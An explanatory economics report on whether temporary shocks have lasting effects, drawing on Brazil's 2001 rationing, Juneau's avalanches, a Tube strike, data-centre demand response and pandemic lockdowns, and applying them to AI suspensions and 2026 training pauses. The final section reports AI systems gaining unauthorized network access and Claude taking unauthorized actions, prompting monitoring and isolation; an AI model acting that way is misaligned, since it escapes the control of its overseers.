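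The largest difference between Bitcoin mining and AI is that miners have no customers to lose, because the network pays whoever finds the block. An AI company that suspends service has contracts, some of them running for 15 years, and users who can switch to a rival. AI also has no equivalent of Bitcoin's difficulty adjustment, which made mining easier and so returned the network to a block every ten minutes while much of its capacity was still missing. If 45% of the world's AI chips went offline, companies would have to turn users away, raise prices or serve smaller models. Higher prices would attract new supply, as higher earnings did in mining. But Bitcoin recovered quickly because the network offered a fixed reward to anyone with a working machine, so its recovery doesn't show whether AI users would come back.

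## Electricity rationing, and data centres that cut power for a few hours

Unlike Bitcoin's network, electricity companies have customers who can learn to do without their product, and some have had to ask those customers to use much less for weeks or months. After two of the sharpest shortages on record, households went on using less electricity for years. Data centres now also cut their power use when electricity is short, usually for a few hours, but their owners still want the postponed work done.

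### Brazil's nine months of rationing

In 2000 Brazil generated 94% of its electricity from rivers. By March 2001, after an exceptionally dry summer, reservoirs in the Southeast and Midwest had reached their lowest level for the season in 40 years. The South had plenty of water but too few power lines to share the surplus. From June 2001 to February 2002 the government rationed electricity in the dry regions and exempted the South. *Hysteresis and the Welfare Effect of Corrective Policies* (Costa and Gerard, 2018) uses the South as a natural comparison group.

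A typical household received a quota of 80% of what it had used a year earlier. Households that exceeded their quotas paid a surcharge of 50% on use above 200 kilowatt-hours a month, or 200% if they used more than 500, and repeat offenders risked losing their power for three to six days. Households that stayed under their quotas could earn a bonus. Daily television reports compared the country's savings with the target. People knew from the start that the programme would probably end in February, so they had little reason to buy new appliances just to cope with it.

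Costa and Gerard compared utilities in the two areas using difference-in-differences and found that rationing cut household electricity use by 23%. The reduction shrank to 13% over the following years, then settled at about 12% from 2006 onwards, with no sign of fading by 2014, 12 years after the programme ended. The average customer used 43 kilowatt-hours a month less during the rationing and 21 less in the long run. Nine months of rationing therefore saved about 390 kilowatt-hours per customer, and changed habits saved about 3,000 over the next 12 years.

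Slower income growth in the rationed regions over the following decade could also have held down electricity use. But the estimate hardly changed when Costa and Gerard controlled for income, prices and employment, and use in the two areas had followed the same trend before 2001. They also compared each rationed utility with a synthetic control, and every utility showed a long-run fall. The national media also carried the conservation appeals to the South, so the comparison may understate the programme's effect.

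A second test used the bills of about three million customers in and around Rio de Janeiro. Customers who had moved house in the months before the rationing received a quota based on their first three bills. Summer bills are higher, so among heavy users the typical summer mover got a quota 32% larger than the typical winter mover's. People with tighter quotas used less electricity, and between 36% and 56% of that difference persisted until 2005. Summer and winter movers had seen the same television appeals, so a lasting change in public attitudes can't explain the difference.

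But the quotas explain only a small part of the 23% fall in electricity use. A quota 10% tighter lowered use by about 1.4%, so a 20% cut in the quota would account for roughly 3 points of the fall. In an earlier paper, *What Changes Energy Consumption, and for How Long?*, Gerard (2013) calculated that households would have to be five times as sensitive to price as usual for the fines and bonuses alone to explain their savings. Gerard attributes much of the rest to appeals to public spirit, which would not accompany an AI company's ordinary outage.

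Surveys suggest that most of the lasting change came from habits. Three years after the rationing, 39% of households that owned electric showers said they used them less than before, and 41% said the same of lights. Only 8% had replaced their lights with more efficient ones, and hardly any had replaced other appliances. Real interest rates of about 45% made new equipment expensive to finance. Fluorescent bulbs spread at least as fast in the South, so they can't explain the gap between the regions. The survey answers rely on memory, and households could choose only one per appliance, so a household that bought better bulbs and also switched them off more often could report only one of those changes.

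### An avalanche in Juneau

Juneau, the capital of Alaska, has about 30,000 people and no power lines to other towns. On 16 April 2008 an avalanche cut the line from its main hydroelectric plant. Diesel generators replaced the lost supply immediately, but they raised the price of electricity by about 500%, to $0.52 per kilowatt-hour, for 45 days. Leighty and Meier's *Short-Term Electricity Conservation in Juneau, Alaska* reports that the town cut its use by about 25% within days. After the repair, use stayed about 8% below its 2007 level.

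Customers can't simply have been responding to higher bills, because most of the fall in electricity use came before the higher rates applied, as Leighty and Meier (2011) report in *Accelerated electricity conservation in Juneau, Alaska*. The utility moved one twenty-second of its customers onto the higher rate each weekday. In a survey, 77% of respondents said they had started saving within a day. They were probably reacting to news of the price, but also to a mistaken fear of blackouts. Only 68% knew that the town was not about to run out of electricity, and 54% said they had saved to help others.

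A smaller avalanche in January 2009 cut the line again for about three weeks. This time the price rose 200%, and use fell to 12% below its 2007 level. Use had already been 8% below that level before the avalanche, so the second shortage reduced it by only about another 4%. It then settled at 10% below the 2007 level. Leighty and Meier suggest that people may learn more from each repeated shortage. They adjusted for the weather but compared the town only with its own past, so the recession of 2008–09 could also explain some of the drop.

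Respondents had taken an average of ten steps to save power and had given up only three of them eight months later. The two-thirds who turned down their heating lowered it from 19.6°C to 16.1°C, then raised it only to 17.6°C. Of those who had shortened their showers, 43% still took shorter ones. Equipment probably mattered more than in Brazil, because two-thirds of respondents said they had fitted efficient light bulbs, about 12 each. The rate can't have been that high across the whole town, because that would have taken about 100,000 bulbs, more than the shops had to sell. Respondents were richer and better educated than their neighbours, and probably keener to save energy. Only 10% had replaced an appliance, and most of those said they would have done so anyway.

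Alec Mesdag, who runs the town's utility, told the interview series Energy in the North (2025) that sales to regular customers did not pass their pre-avalanche level until about 2017. That fits a level effect. In a longer report on the episode, Leighty and Meier (2010) put the town's earlier growth at 1.4% a year. If electricity use fell 10% and then grew at that rate, it would take about seven and a half years to recover and would still be 10% below its old trend. But lighting became more efficient across the United States in those years, so some of the slow growth would probably have happened without the avalanche.

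### A two-day strike on the London Underground

A strike by London Underground staff on 5 and 6 February 2014 closed 171 of the network's 270 stations for at least part of the time. In *The Benefits of Forced Experimentation*, Larcom, Rauch and Willems (2015) used travel-card records to follow 18,113 regular commuters from two and a half weeks before the strike to the end of the following week, to find out whether those who had to change routes went back to their old ones.

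Most commuters returned to their old route after the strike, but some kept the new one. Among 6,946 commuters who had made an identical journey every morning before the strike, those who had to change route were about 5.4 percentage points more likely than the others to be on a different route afterwards. *The upside of London Tube strikes* (Larcom, Rauch and Willems, 2015) summarises this as about one commuter in 20.

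That is probably an upper estimate. It counts people as affected if they travelled differently during the strike, and people who readily change route are likely to do so again afterwards. Counting only those whose usual first or last station closed avoids this problem and halves the estimate to 2.6 points. But that definition treats people who lost the station where they changed trains as unaffected, which biases the result downwards. The data cover only six working days after the strike, so "lasting" has a much weaker meaning here than in Brazil.

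Larcom and colleagues think the strike gave commuters information. The Tube map badly distorts distances, and the effect was stronger where the distortion was greater. Two days is also a short time to form a habit. Some commuters alternated between the old and new routes for a few days before settling on one, which looks more like comparing routes than following a habit.

### What makes a change outlast a shortage

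| Case | Length | Change during it | Change afterwards | Observed for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil, 2001–02 | 9 months | −23% household electricity | −12% | 12 years |
| Juneau, 2008 | 45 days | −25% electricity, against 2007 | −8% | About 7 months |
| Juneau, 2009 | About 3 weeks | −12%, against 2007 | −10% | Rest of 2009 |
| London, 2014 | 2 days | Most stations closed | 3–5 in 100 regular commuters on a new route | 6 working days |

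New equipment, new habits and information about alternatives can all produce these results. Equipment keeps saving energy without further effort, but people need money and time to buy it. Habits need repetition, which nine months of rationing allowed. Information can change what people do within two days if a better option already existed and they had not noticed it.

Of the Brazilian households that kept within their quotas, 91% said doing so had been "not difficult at all" or "not very difficult". The mechanisms overlap, because learning how little comfort they would lose made the new habits easier for these households to keep. For an AI service, the equivalent of equipment would be software that lets a business switch between suppliers. A business that built this software during a long suspension would still have it at the next one.

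What people learn also determines whether total demand falls. London's commuters found another way to make the same journey, so the strike did not necessarily reduce travel, whereas Brazil's households found that they could manage with less electricity. An AI user cut off for two weeks could discover that a cheaper rival is good enough and switch to it, or that they write emails quickly without help and use less AI altogether.

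Brazil and Juneau are also extreme cases, with the largest cuts of any temporary shortages on record, which is one reason researchers studied them so closely. Arizona saved 6% in 2004 and Tokyo 4.5% in 2003, according to the longer Juneau report, and such small adjustments give people less chance to change their routines. California's 2001 shortage is some evidence that smaller cuts can also have lasting effects. Californians cut their use by about 7%, and about half of that saving remained in 2002.

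### How a data centre cuts its power

Utilities pay some customers to use less electricity when the grid is under strain, a practice known as demand response. Planners worry about a rebound called snapback. If thousands of homes switch off their air conditioners for two hours, the houses warm up, and the air conditioners then run harder than usual to cool them, which can move the peak to a later hour.

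AI data centres can delay some work, such as training models and processing large batches of documents, but not other work, such as answering a person in a chat window. Emerald AI, which sells software for managing data centres' power, worked out a scheme with its partners that sorts jobs into four tiers. Jobs in the strictest tier, Flex 0, must not slow down. Flex 1 jobs may lose up to 10% of their average speed over a period of three to six hours, Flex 2 jobs up to 25% and Flex 3 jobs up to 50%.

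When the grid operator asks for a cut, it specifies the size, start time and duration. The software predicts how much power it would save by slowing or stopping each job, then chooses a combination that meets the target without breaking any job's limit. It can slow a job by capping the power each chip draws or by giving the job fewer chips. It can also pause a job after saving a checkpoint, a copy of the work so far from which the job can resume. Live requests can go to a data centre in another region. When the event ends, the software raises the power gradually and restarts the paused jobs.

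*Turning AI Data Centers into Grid-Interactive Assets* (Colangelo, Coskun and colleagues, 2025) describes the first field trial, at an Oracle data centre in Phoenix, Arizona. On 1 and 3 May 2025, while demand on the local grid was at its peak, Emerald AI's software cut the power of a 256-chip cluster by 25% for three hours. It took 15 minutes to lower the power and 15 minutes to raise it again. The utilities also required the cluster to stay below its earlier level after the event, to prevent snapback, a rebound in power use. Every job stayed within its limits, both in these events and across all 33 experiments.

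Jobs could lose work and still stay within the limits. The researchers chose the mix of jobs and, with industry partners, the limits. In one mix, 14 of the 32 machines handled live requests, which could not slow down, and the other 18 ran training and related jobs. If every job had slowed as much as its tier allowed, the cluster would have lost 25% of its output, the same percentage as the power cut. The trial shows that software can precisely hit a power target when enough of the work is flexible. It is weaker evidence about a data centre that mainly answers live requests.

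### The trials and agreements of 2026

A later trial in London tested longer cuts. Williams, Colangelo and colleagues (2026), in *Power-Flexible AI Data Centers*, ran 96 newer Nvidia chips drawing 130 kilowatts for five days, while Britain's National Grid and a research institute sent 22 requests to cut power. When requests came without warning, the cluster cut its power by about 30% within 40 seconds. Other requests were for cuts of 10% to 40% lasting two to ten hours. The software postponed flexible jobs to quieter periods, and high-priority jobs ran at nearly full speed.

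The same researchers also moved work between cities. They limited the power of a cluster in Ashburn, Virginia, for three hours, and a load balancer, which distributes requests among machines, sent part of Ashburn's traffic to a matching cluster in Chicago. The Chicago cluster's power use rose by 3.1 kilowatts, and Ashburn users waited about 30 milliseconds longer for an answer to begin. Chinese Bitcoin miners had needed trucks to make a comparable move across borders, and it took them months.

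These trials were small, and Emerald AI ran them with companies that would gain from them, including the chip seller Nvidia. Commercial agreements cover much larger loads. Google's contracts with American utilities include a total of 1 gigawatt of demand response, which it will provide by limiting or shifting some of its machine-learning work, Terrell writes in *Google Signs Deal for Demand Response Capacity for Data Centers*. OpenAI agreed to cut grid electricity use at a planned 3.2-gigawatt site in Georgia by up to 1 gigawatt when the grid is under stress, according to CNA's *Data centers' 'flexible' power usage could save the grid billions*. Texas regulators approved an AI data centre beside a wind farm on condition that it cuts its power quickly in emergencies, Wilden (2026) reported in *Texas approves AI data center co-location next to wind farm*.

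A data centre can keep computing when its grid power is cut if it has another source of electricity. During a storm last winter, the US Department of Energy told data centres in the country's largest regional grid to run on their backup generators, according to CNA's *Stressed US grid forcing data centers to get more flexible*. OpenAI could meet its commitment the same way if it had generators or batteries on site. The incentive to do so is strong, since one consultancy estimates that downtime costs a data centre about $9,000 a minute, or $1.6 million for three hours.

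### Electricity saved and electricity deferred

The Phoenix cuts involved very little energy. If all 256 chips had been drawing their full rated power of 400 watts, a 25% cut for three hours would have reduced consumption by about 77 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an average American household uses in two and a half days. The researchers measured whether the cluster met its power target, whether jobs stayed within their limits and how accurate their predictions were. None of those measures gives the total electricity the jobs used from start to finish, which is needed to tell whether the cuts saved electricity or only delayed its use.

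A cluster needs spare capacity to make up lost work in a snapback, when its power rises above normal after a cut. Suppose a cluster can draw 100 kilowatts but normally draws 80, and its output is proportional to its power. Cutting its power by 25%, to 60 kilowatts, for three hours loses 60 kilowatt-hours' worth of work. The cluster can make up all of it by running at 100 kilowatts, 25% above normal, for the next three hours, but it then saves no electricity overall.

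Now suppose the cluster already runs at its full 100 kilowatts because a long queue of jobs is waiting. The same percentage cut means the cluster does 75 kilowatt-hours less work, or 45 minutes' worth at full power. It can't run any harder afterwards, so there is no snapback, and every job in the queue finishes 45 minutes late. The electricity bill is lower only because the cluster has done less work, and people still want that work done.

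Some of the saving could be real, because chips usually need less electricity per calculation when they run more slowly. If a 25% cut in a chip's power lowers its output by only 15%, each unit of work takes about 12% less electricity. But the job also takes longer, and the memory, network equipment and cooling draw power throughout. An operator could keep the lower power cap permanently, which would be hysteresis in energy use, but a company with too few chips has a strong reason to remove the cap as soon as the event ends.

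Data centres differ from the households in Brazil and Juneau mainly in that they postpone their electricity use instead of giving it up. A household that skipped a hot shower in July did not need an extra one in March, and many households found that they were content with less. A company that needs a trained model still needs it after a three-hour slowdown. Its engineers learn which jobs can wait, but they have little reason to want less computing.

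Some of the contrast may be due to the length of the cuts. Nobody has rationed a data centre's power for nine months and then tracked its electricity use for years. AI companies rationed for that long might switch to smaller models or write more efficient software, and keep using them afterwards. The Brazilian evidence is of little help in predicting how businesses would react, because Costa and Gerard studied only households.

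Demand response could still have a lasting effect on electricity use by letting more data centres connect to the grid. Semafor's *Data centers' new strategy to reduce power crunch* (2026) explains that data centres agree to occasional cuts in exchange for money or faster connections. Colangelo and colleagues cite estimates that cuts of about 25% for up to 200 hours a year could make room for as much as 100 gigawatts of new data centres in the United States without extensive construction of power plants and lines. Since 200 hours is 2.3% of a year, these cuts would lower a data centre's annual electricity use by less than 0.6%, even if it never made up the missed work. The new data centres would use about 876 terawatt-hours a year at full power, more than four times what all American data centres used in 2024. Few would run at full power all year, but even a tenth of that figure would far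 exceed what the cuts could save.

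## The pandemic lockdowns of 2020

Brazil's rationing, Juneau's avalanche and London's strike each restricted one service in one place. In spring 2020, governments restricted travel, shops and offices across most of the world at once to slow the spread of COVID-19. People travelled less and moved much of their shopping and office work home, a global case of displacement. Carbon dioxide emissions soon recovered, and online shopping fell back close to its earlier trend, but Americans still work from home nearly four times as much as in 2019.

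### Emissions and electricity

Countries report their carbon dioxide emissions only once a year, so in 2020 researchers had to estimate daily figures. They graded each country's restrictions from 0 to 3, used traffic, flight and electricity data to work out how much each grade reduced activity, and applied those reductions to the country's normal emissions. They estimated that global emissions on 7 April, the lowest day, were 17% below the 2019 average, with a range of 11% to 25%. In a later update, *Supplemental data to: Temporary reduction in daily global CO2 emissions*, they raised the estimated drop to 19%.

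Travel fell much more than electricity use. On 7 April, aviation emissions were down 60% and surface transport emissions were down 36%, but power generation emissions were down only 7%. The strictest lockdowns cut electricity demand by about 15%, while households used about 5% more energy.

The fall in emissions over the whole year was much smaller, because the strictest restrictions lasted only weeks. In spring 2020 the researchers projected a drop of about 4% if life returned to normal by mid-June and 7.5% if some restrictions lasted until December. *Global carbon dioxide emissions* (2026), a summary of an annual count of the world's emissions published by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, puts the actual fall at 5.7%. Emissions fell 1.5% in the 2009 financial crisis.

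Emissions have since passed their pre-pandemic level. The Global Carbon Project's *Fossil fuel CO2 emissions hit record high in 2025* (2025) projected fossil fuel emissions of 38.1 billion tonnes for that year. CSIRO reports a projection of 38.2 billion tonnes for 2026, 0.4% below a revised figure for 2025.

A new record doesn't prove that emissions have returned to the path they would have followed without the pandemic, because they were already growing before it. They had risen by about 1% a year over the previous decade, though not in 2019, when they were roughly 36.5 billion tonnes. Seven more years of 1% growth would have taken them to about 39.1 billion tonnes, so the 2026 projection is about 2% below the old trend. That gap is smaller than the 5% uncertainty in the annual totals, and other causes explain it better than the lockdowns do. According to CSIRO, solar power, wind power and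 electric vehicles will avoid about 0.5 billion tonnes more in 2026 than in 2025, so a single year's growth in these technologies accounts for over half the gap. The conflict in Iran has also raised energy prices and lowered oil use this year.

Energy prices rose sharply from late 2021 and again after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, while parts shortages limited car production. Both could have reduced fuel use independently of the lockdowns, so low emissions in those years would be poor evidence of a lasting change in behaviour.

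Emissions recovered easily because the lockdowns left the equipment that burns fuel in place. Owners could use their cars and aircraft again as soon as they needed them. The financial crisis had also idled factories without removing them, and emissions jumped 5.1% in 2010, returning to their previous path. The oil crises of the 1970s and early 1980s had a more lasting effect because expensive oil gave people a reason to buy more efficient equipment and develop other sources of energy. Drivers confined to home in April 2020 had no such reason because they were not buying petrol.

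### Online shopping

*E-commerce During Covid* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022) uses Mastercard transactions to estimate the online share of consumer spending in 47 economies. The average share rose from 10.3% in 2019 to a peak of 14.9%, then fell to 12.2% in 2021. Growth at the 2018–2019 trend would have brought it to about 11.6% by then, so only about 0.6 points of the increase remained beyond that trend.

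A revised version, *Back to Trend* (Alcedo, Cavallo and colleagues, 2022), extended the data to April 2023. On average the online share was then 16% above its pre-pandemic level, compared with the 15% that the old trend predicted. Countries differed widely, as the table shows. Its percentages are relative to each country's online share before the pandemic.

| Economy | Highest month, against 2019 | 2021, against trend | April 2023, against trend |
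|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | +83% | +47% | +60% |
| Norway | +29% | +23% | +29% |
| Italy | +74% | +9% | +24% |
| United Kingdom | +40% | +13% | +6% |
| United States | +19% | −2% | +6% |
| Germany | +72% | −3% | −2% |
| New Zealand | +39% | +18% | −4% |
| Brazil | +55% | +13% | −11% |
| Malaysia | +62% | +8% | −23% |

The last column measures online spending as a share of card payments and the others as a share of all consumption, so small differences between columns mean little. Brazil's change is too large to be explained by the difference in measures. In 2021 the lockdowns seemed to have permanently increased online shopping there, but by 2023 its online share was below the old trend.

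The average result depends heavily on that trend, which the researchers estimated from only 24 months of data and extended over more than three years. If online shopping would have grown at half its earlier pace without the pandemic, the counterfactual in April 2023 would have been about 7.5% above the old level instead of 15%, and the lasting gain would be about 8 points instead of 1. Large economies also kept more of the increase than the average country. When the researchers weighted countries by spending, a fifth of the peak gap remained in April 2023.

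Later data also contradicted the paper's early finding on restaurants. Its first version, which used data up to September 2021, reported a longer-lasting shift to online ordering. Restaurants' online share had risen from 7.3% in 2019 to a peak of 32.6%, but by April 2023 it was below its old trend. Drug stores, clothing shops and sellers of electrical appliances kept some of their online gains.

Government support payments are an important confound. Households received extra money when they had few places to spend it except online, and Alcedo and colleagues found that strict restrictions raised the online share more in countries that spent more on support. The payments could explain part of both the jump and the fall. However, the study's measure of support is one total per country, so it can't show whether the online share dropped when the payments stopped.

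Learning to shop online doesn't seem to have been enough to keep people doing it. The online share of spending fell even as the proportion of consumers who had ever bought something online kept rising. That proportion could hardly fall, because it counts anyone who has bought online even once, but many people who had learned to shop online during the lockdowns evidently preferred to go back to shops when they could.

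Shopify, a Canadian company whose software runs online shops, had expanded because it expected the jump in online shopping to last. In July 2022 its chief executive, Tobi Lütke, told staff that the company was cutting about 10% of its workforce. He said he had bet that online shopping's share of spending would permanently leap ahead by five or even ten years, but the share was back roughly where pre-pandemic data would have put it.

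The online share of American retail spending had returned to its old trend by May 2021, but rose again with later waves of infection and did not settle back until early 2023. A company watching the figures in the meantime had some reason to think, wrongly, that the growth had resumed. An AI company that gains customers during a rival's suspension faces a milder form of the same problem, because it can't tell from its first weeks of sales how many of the new customers will stay.

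### Working from home

The best evidence for a lasting change comes from office work. Americans worked less than 0.5% of their paid days at home in 1965, according to *The Evolution of Work from Home* (Barrero, Bloom and Davis, 2023). The share rose to about 7% by 2019, jumped to 61.5% in May 2020 and was 28% in June 2023. In July 2026 it was about 26%, according to *SWAA September 2026 Updates* (Barrero, Bloom and colleagues, 2026), a summary of their monthly survey of working-age Americans.

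They describe the increase as equivalent to almost 40 years of growth at the pre-pandemic pace. At that pace, about half a point a year, the share would probably have reached about 10% by 2026 without the pandemic. About 16 of the 19 points added since 2019 are therefore above the old trend.

The survey may slightly overstate the level because people answer it online, and the researchers acknowledge that it may include too many who are comfortable with technology. But a separate Census Bureau survey gave the same 28% in June 2023, so this bias can't account for much of the increase.

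The share of work done from home may still be falling slowly. Among people with a four-year degree, it fell from 34.8% in 2023 to 30.8% in the first part of 2026, and among those with graduate degrees, from 36.0% to 32.7%. Barrero and colleagues describe the pattern as stabilising, which fits workers with a high-school education or less (20.1% to 19.1%) better than it fits graduates. Monthly figures vary too much to settle the question. The *Work from Home Rate* on the St. Louis Federal Reserve's FRED website, which uses the same survey, was 24.5% in January 2026 and 26.9% in March. Even if the decline among graduates continues, their share will remain far above its pre-pandemic level for years.

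In 2021, when offices were still partly closed, *Why Working from Home Will Stick* by Barrero, Bloom and Davis forecast that Americans would work 20% of full workdays from home after the pandemic. This was somewhat too low, whereas Lütke's forecast for online shopping in the same period was much too high. Both forecasts relied on data from the middle of the shock, but Barrero, Bloom and Davis had asked tens of thousands of workers how working from home had gone and what their employers planned to do next, information that sales figures alone don't contain.

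### Why the office lost workers and shops won customers back

Before 2020, most people had bought something online or could easily have tried it, so the lockdowns taught shoppers little about whether they would like it. Few office workers had tried working from home for months, and fewer still had done so while their colleagues, customers and suppliers did the same. Barrero, Bloom and Davis (2021) argue in *Why Working from Home Will Stick* that this experiment produced information no single company could have obtained. Most American workers found themselves more productive at home than they had expected, and those who exceeded their expectations by more also reported that their employers planned more days of home working after the pandemic. A recent revision of the paper uses an economic model to estimate that this forced experimentation explains over 90% of the lasting rise in home working.

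Another model, from *Why Remote Work Stuck* (Valdes-Bobes and Lukianova, 2025), instead attributes 60% of the increase in remote work between 2019 and 2024 to workers placing more value on flexibility, 30% to better technology and 10% to changes in the workforce's skills. The two explanations may overlap, since people often value something more after trying it. A worker who discovered that skipping the commute was worth a pay cut would count as having learned something in the first model and as having changed preferences in the second. The disagreement over technology matters more, because if better video calls and shared documents explain 30% of the rise, some of it would have happened without a pandemic.

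Workers could stay home after a lockdown even if they had learned nothing from it, because commuting to an office is worth more when colleagues are there too. Suppose that going in is worth $5 a day to a worker when the office is empty, rising evenly to $55 when everyone is there, and that the commute costs $30. The trip is then worthwhile only if more than half of the worker's colleagues come in. Workers who all commute will keep doing so, but if a lockdown empties the office and then ends, nobody wants to be the first to return, even though the job has not changed. In a small town where the commute costs $4, going in is worthwhile even when the office is empty, so workers come back.

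Monte, Porcher and Rossi-Hansberg (2025), in *Remote Work and City Structure*, built a model on the coordination argument and compared it with mobile phone location data. Commuting trips had settled at 60% of their earlier level in the largest American cities but had fully recovered in small ones. According to a summary by the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute, the researchers analysed 274 cities and expect only those with the right balance of costs and benefits, generally large ones, to stay in the new pattern. The difference between cities fits the argument but isn't conclusive, because large cities also have more of the finance, technology and professional jobs that people can do at home.

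Shopping has no comparable threshold. A shopper could return to a clothes shop in 2022 whether or not other customers came back the same day, provided the shop had stayed in business.

Investment made the change in working patterns harder to reverse. The cleanest evidence is from Australia, where Ketter, Morris and Yu (2025) used difference-in-differences to compare office workers in the three states with much heavier lockdowns to similar workers elsewhere. Through 2023, workers in those three states did 43% more of their work at home, a difference of half a day a week. The effect was larger where lockdowns had been heavier. Employers had given up office space and advertised remote jobs, and employees had moved away from city centres and equipped home offices.

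Unlike the American figures, this comparison controls for several confounds. Every state had access to the same video-calling software and faced the same rise in energy prices, so neither can explain the difference between states. But the comparison measures only the effect of additional lockdown, so it may underestimate the effect of lockdowns as a whole. If half a day is a 43% increase, workers in the less affected states were already at home for about 1.2 days a week, and some of that was probably due to their own, lighter lockdowns and to the habits of employers based elsewhere.

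### From lockdowns to AI suspensions

The lockdowns lasted weeks or months and affected most of the economy. AI suspensions have been shorter and have usually affected one product, so all the mechanisms that kept people working from home after the lockdowns are weaker in their case. While Claude Fable 5 was withdrawn, companies had little time to sign leases, move staff or retrain them, and none had to try working without AI at the same time as all its customers and suppliers.

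AI users could still learn quickly from a suspension, as commuters did during London's Tube strike, because they can test a rival model in an afternoon. But businesses that already pay for several AI suppliers are more like the shoppers of 2020 than the office workers, because they have already tried the alternatives and chosen between them. A company that has used only one supplier would learn more.

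A suspension might have lasting effects inside a company by pushing a whole team to switch models together. If the team has built its shared instructions and software around one model, its members gain little by switching separately. After switching together, they would have as little reason to return separately. Their demand would move to another model without shrinking, as office work moved to people's homes in 2020.

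AI data centres are more like the cars and aircraft. Their chips stay in place during a suspension and can restart as soon as it ends, so there is little reason to expect a short suspension to cause a lasting fall in electricity use. A halt to all AI services for several months would be more like the lockdowns, but no AI suspension so far has come close to that. The Australian results suggest that the effects of such a halt would grow with its length.

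## The training pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic in 2026

Italy's block and the order against Fable 5 each stopped people from using a finished model. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic also held up parts of their own training, which could delay later models. OpenAI halted some of its training twice, for two weeks in the summer and for 11 days in September. Anthropic postponed its next large training run from November to January. Both companies kept releasing new models, with no clear slowdown. But Anthropic's delay is too recent to have affected any product, and the monitoring OpenAI introduced may cost it as much as its pauses did.

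### What stopped and what continued

Companies train large models in two main stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as repairing a program, and the training strengthens behaviour that scores well. Reinforcement learning needs a lot of inference, which means running the model to produce output.

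OpenAI's two pauses followed incidents in which its AI systems gained access to networks they had no permission to use. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement-learning run stayed on hold afterwards, while smaller runs and tests continued. OpenAI had also stopped running its most advanced models on research computers wherever they could execute code or reach the internet, then decided job by job what could resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra, its next model, were still waiting to move to more secure systems, with safety research given priority.

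In September OpenAI halted training, evaluation and tool use of its most capable models. It restarted reinforcement learning and internal inference on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. OpenAI did not announce the restart until 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

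Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic said in mid-August that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its risk report, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Two weeks later, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments to install real-time monitoring and strengthen their isolation, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

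The longer delay came in the autumn, when Anthropic put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei (2026), who runs the company, announced the delay on 30 November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He wanted better protection for the model's weights (its trained parameters) and better alignment, meaning how reliably it behaves as its makers intend. He wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that Anthropic would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledged in a note to the essay that smaller-scale research was continuing and would make up some, but not all, of the lost time.

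None of these pauses was a complete halt, so their length in days is a poor guide to how much work the companies lost. OpenAI's pauses total 25 days, but if its largest run started only on 1 October, that run waited at least 44 days after the August statement. Researchers who could test ideas on smaller models during those weeks, however, may have lost very little.

### Release dates before and after

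The companies' releases are the easiest dated evidence to collect.

| Date in 2026 | Company | Event |
|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI | Businesses use GPT-5.6 Sol heavily |
| Before 18 August | OpenAI | Pauses some reinforcement learning for two weeks |
| 1 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.1 |
| By 11 September | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6 Astra |
| About 20 September | OpenAI | Begins 11-day pause |
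| 22 September | Anthropic | Releases Claude Opus 5.5 |
| 28 September | OpenAI | Halts the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 October | OpenAI | Resumes training |
| Mid-October to 18 November | Google | Releases four Gemini 4 models |
| 9 November | Anthropic | Releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 |
| Mid-November | OpenAI | Releases GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol |

OpenAI released a new main model about every two months, before and after its pauses. The exception was GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company withheld because its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. If OpenAI had released GPT-6.1 at the end of September, customers would have had it for about seven weeks before GPT-6.2 came out.

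It is unclear from the release dates whether those seven weeks delayed OpenAI's progress. GPT-6.2 may have been due in mid-November all along, in which case OpenAI lost the sales of one model and its later models are on time. Or GPT-6.2 may be roughly GPT-6.1 with its behaviour repaired, in which case every later model could be up to seven weeks late.

Anthropic released new versions of Fable slightly faster after its partial pause in the summer. Fable 5.1 came 84 days after Fable 5, and Fable 5.2 came 69 days after Fable 5.1. However, a company can keep to a schedule by putting less into each release, and release dates would not show that.

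### Measures of capability

A continuous measure of capability, such as the length of task that models can complete (in hours of skilled human work), would be more informative than release dates. In June this length was doubling about every four months, compared with every seven months previously, according to The Executive Brief's *Anthropic says slow AI sprints as it files a confidential IPO*. If a pause stopped all progress on this measure and growth then resumed at the same rate (a level effect), the length would stay 6% below its old path after an 11-day pause, 13% below after 25 days and 21% below after six weeks. After a six-week pause, a model that would otherwise have handled a 20-hour task would handle one of just under 16 hours.

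Those are upper limits for pauses as partial as these, unless a company also moves people or chips away from capability work. They are small compared with the changes in the trend. METR reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in the autumn. It estimated that the company was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year before, largely because AI was helping with the work, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei's first essay on the subject, dates the acceleration across the industry to roughly the summer, when the first pauses took place.

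If progress speeds up around the time of a pause, the speedup can completely hide the pause's effect. Suppose that task length doubled every four months until the end of June and would have doubled every three months from then on. If a company lost 25 days of that faster growth to pauses, its models' task length on 1 December would be about 11% above the old trend but 17% below where it would have been without the pauses. Anyone who extended the trend from the first half of the year would conclude that the pauses had no effect.

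The case that the pauses slowed progress therefore depends heavily on the companies' own accounts. OpenAI wrote in August that meeting its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". On 30 November, in *People must remain in control of the future*, it wrote that the September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". OpenAI did not quantify the delay in either statement.

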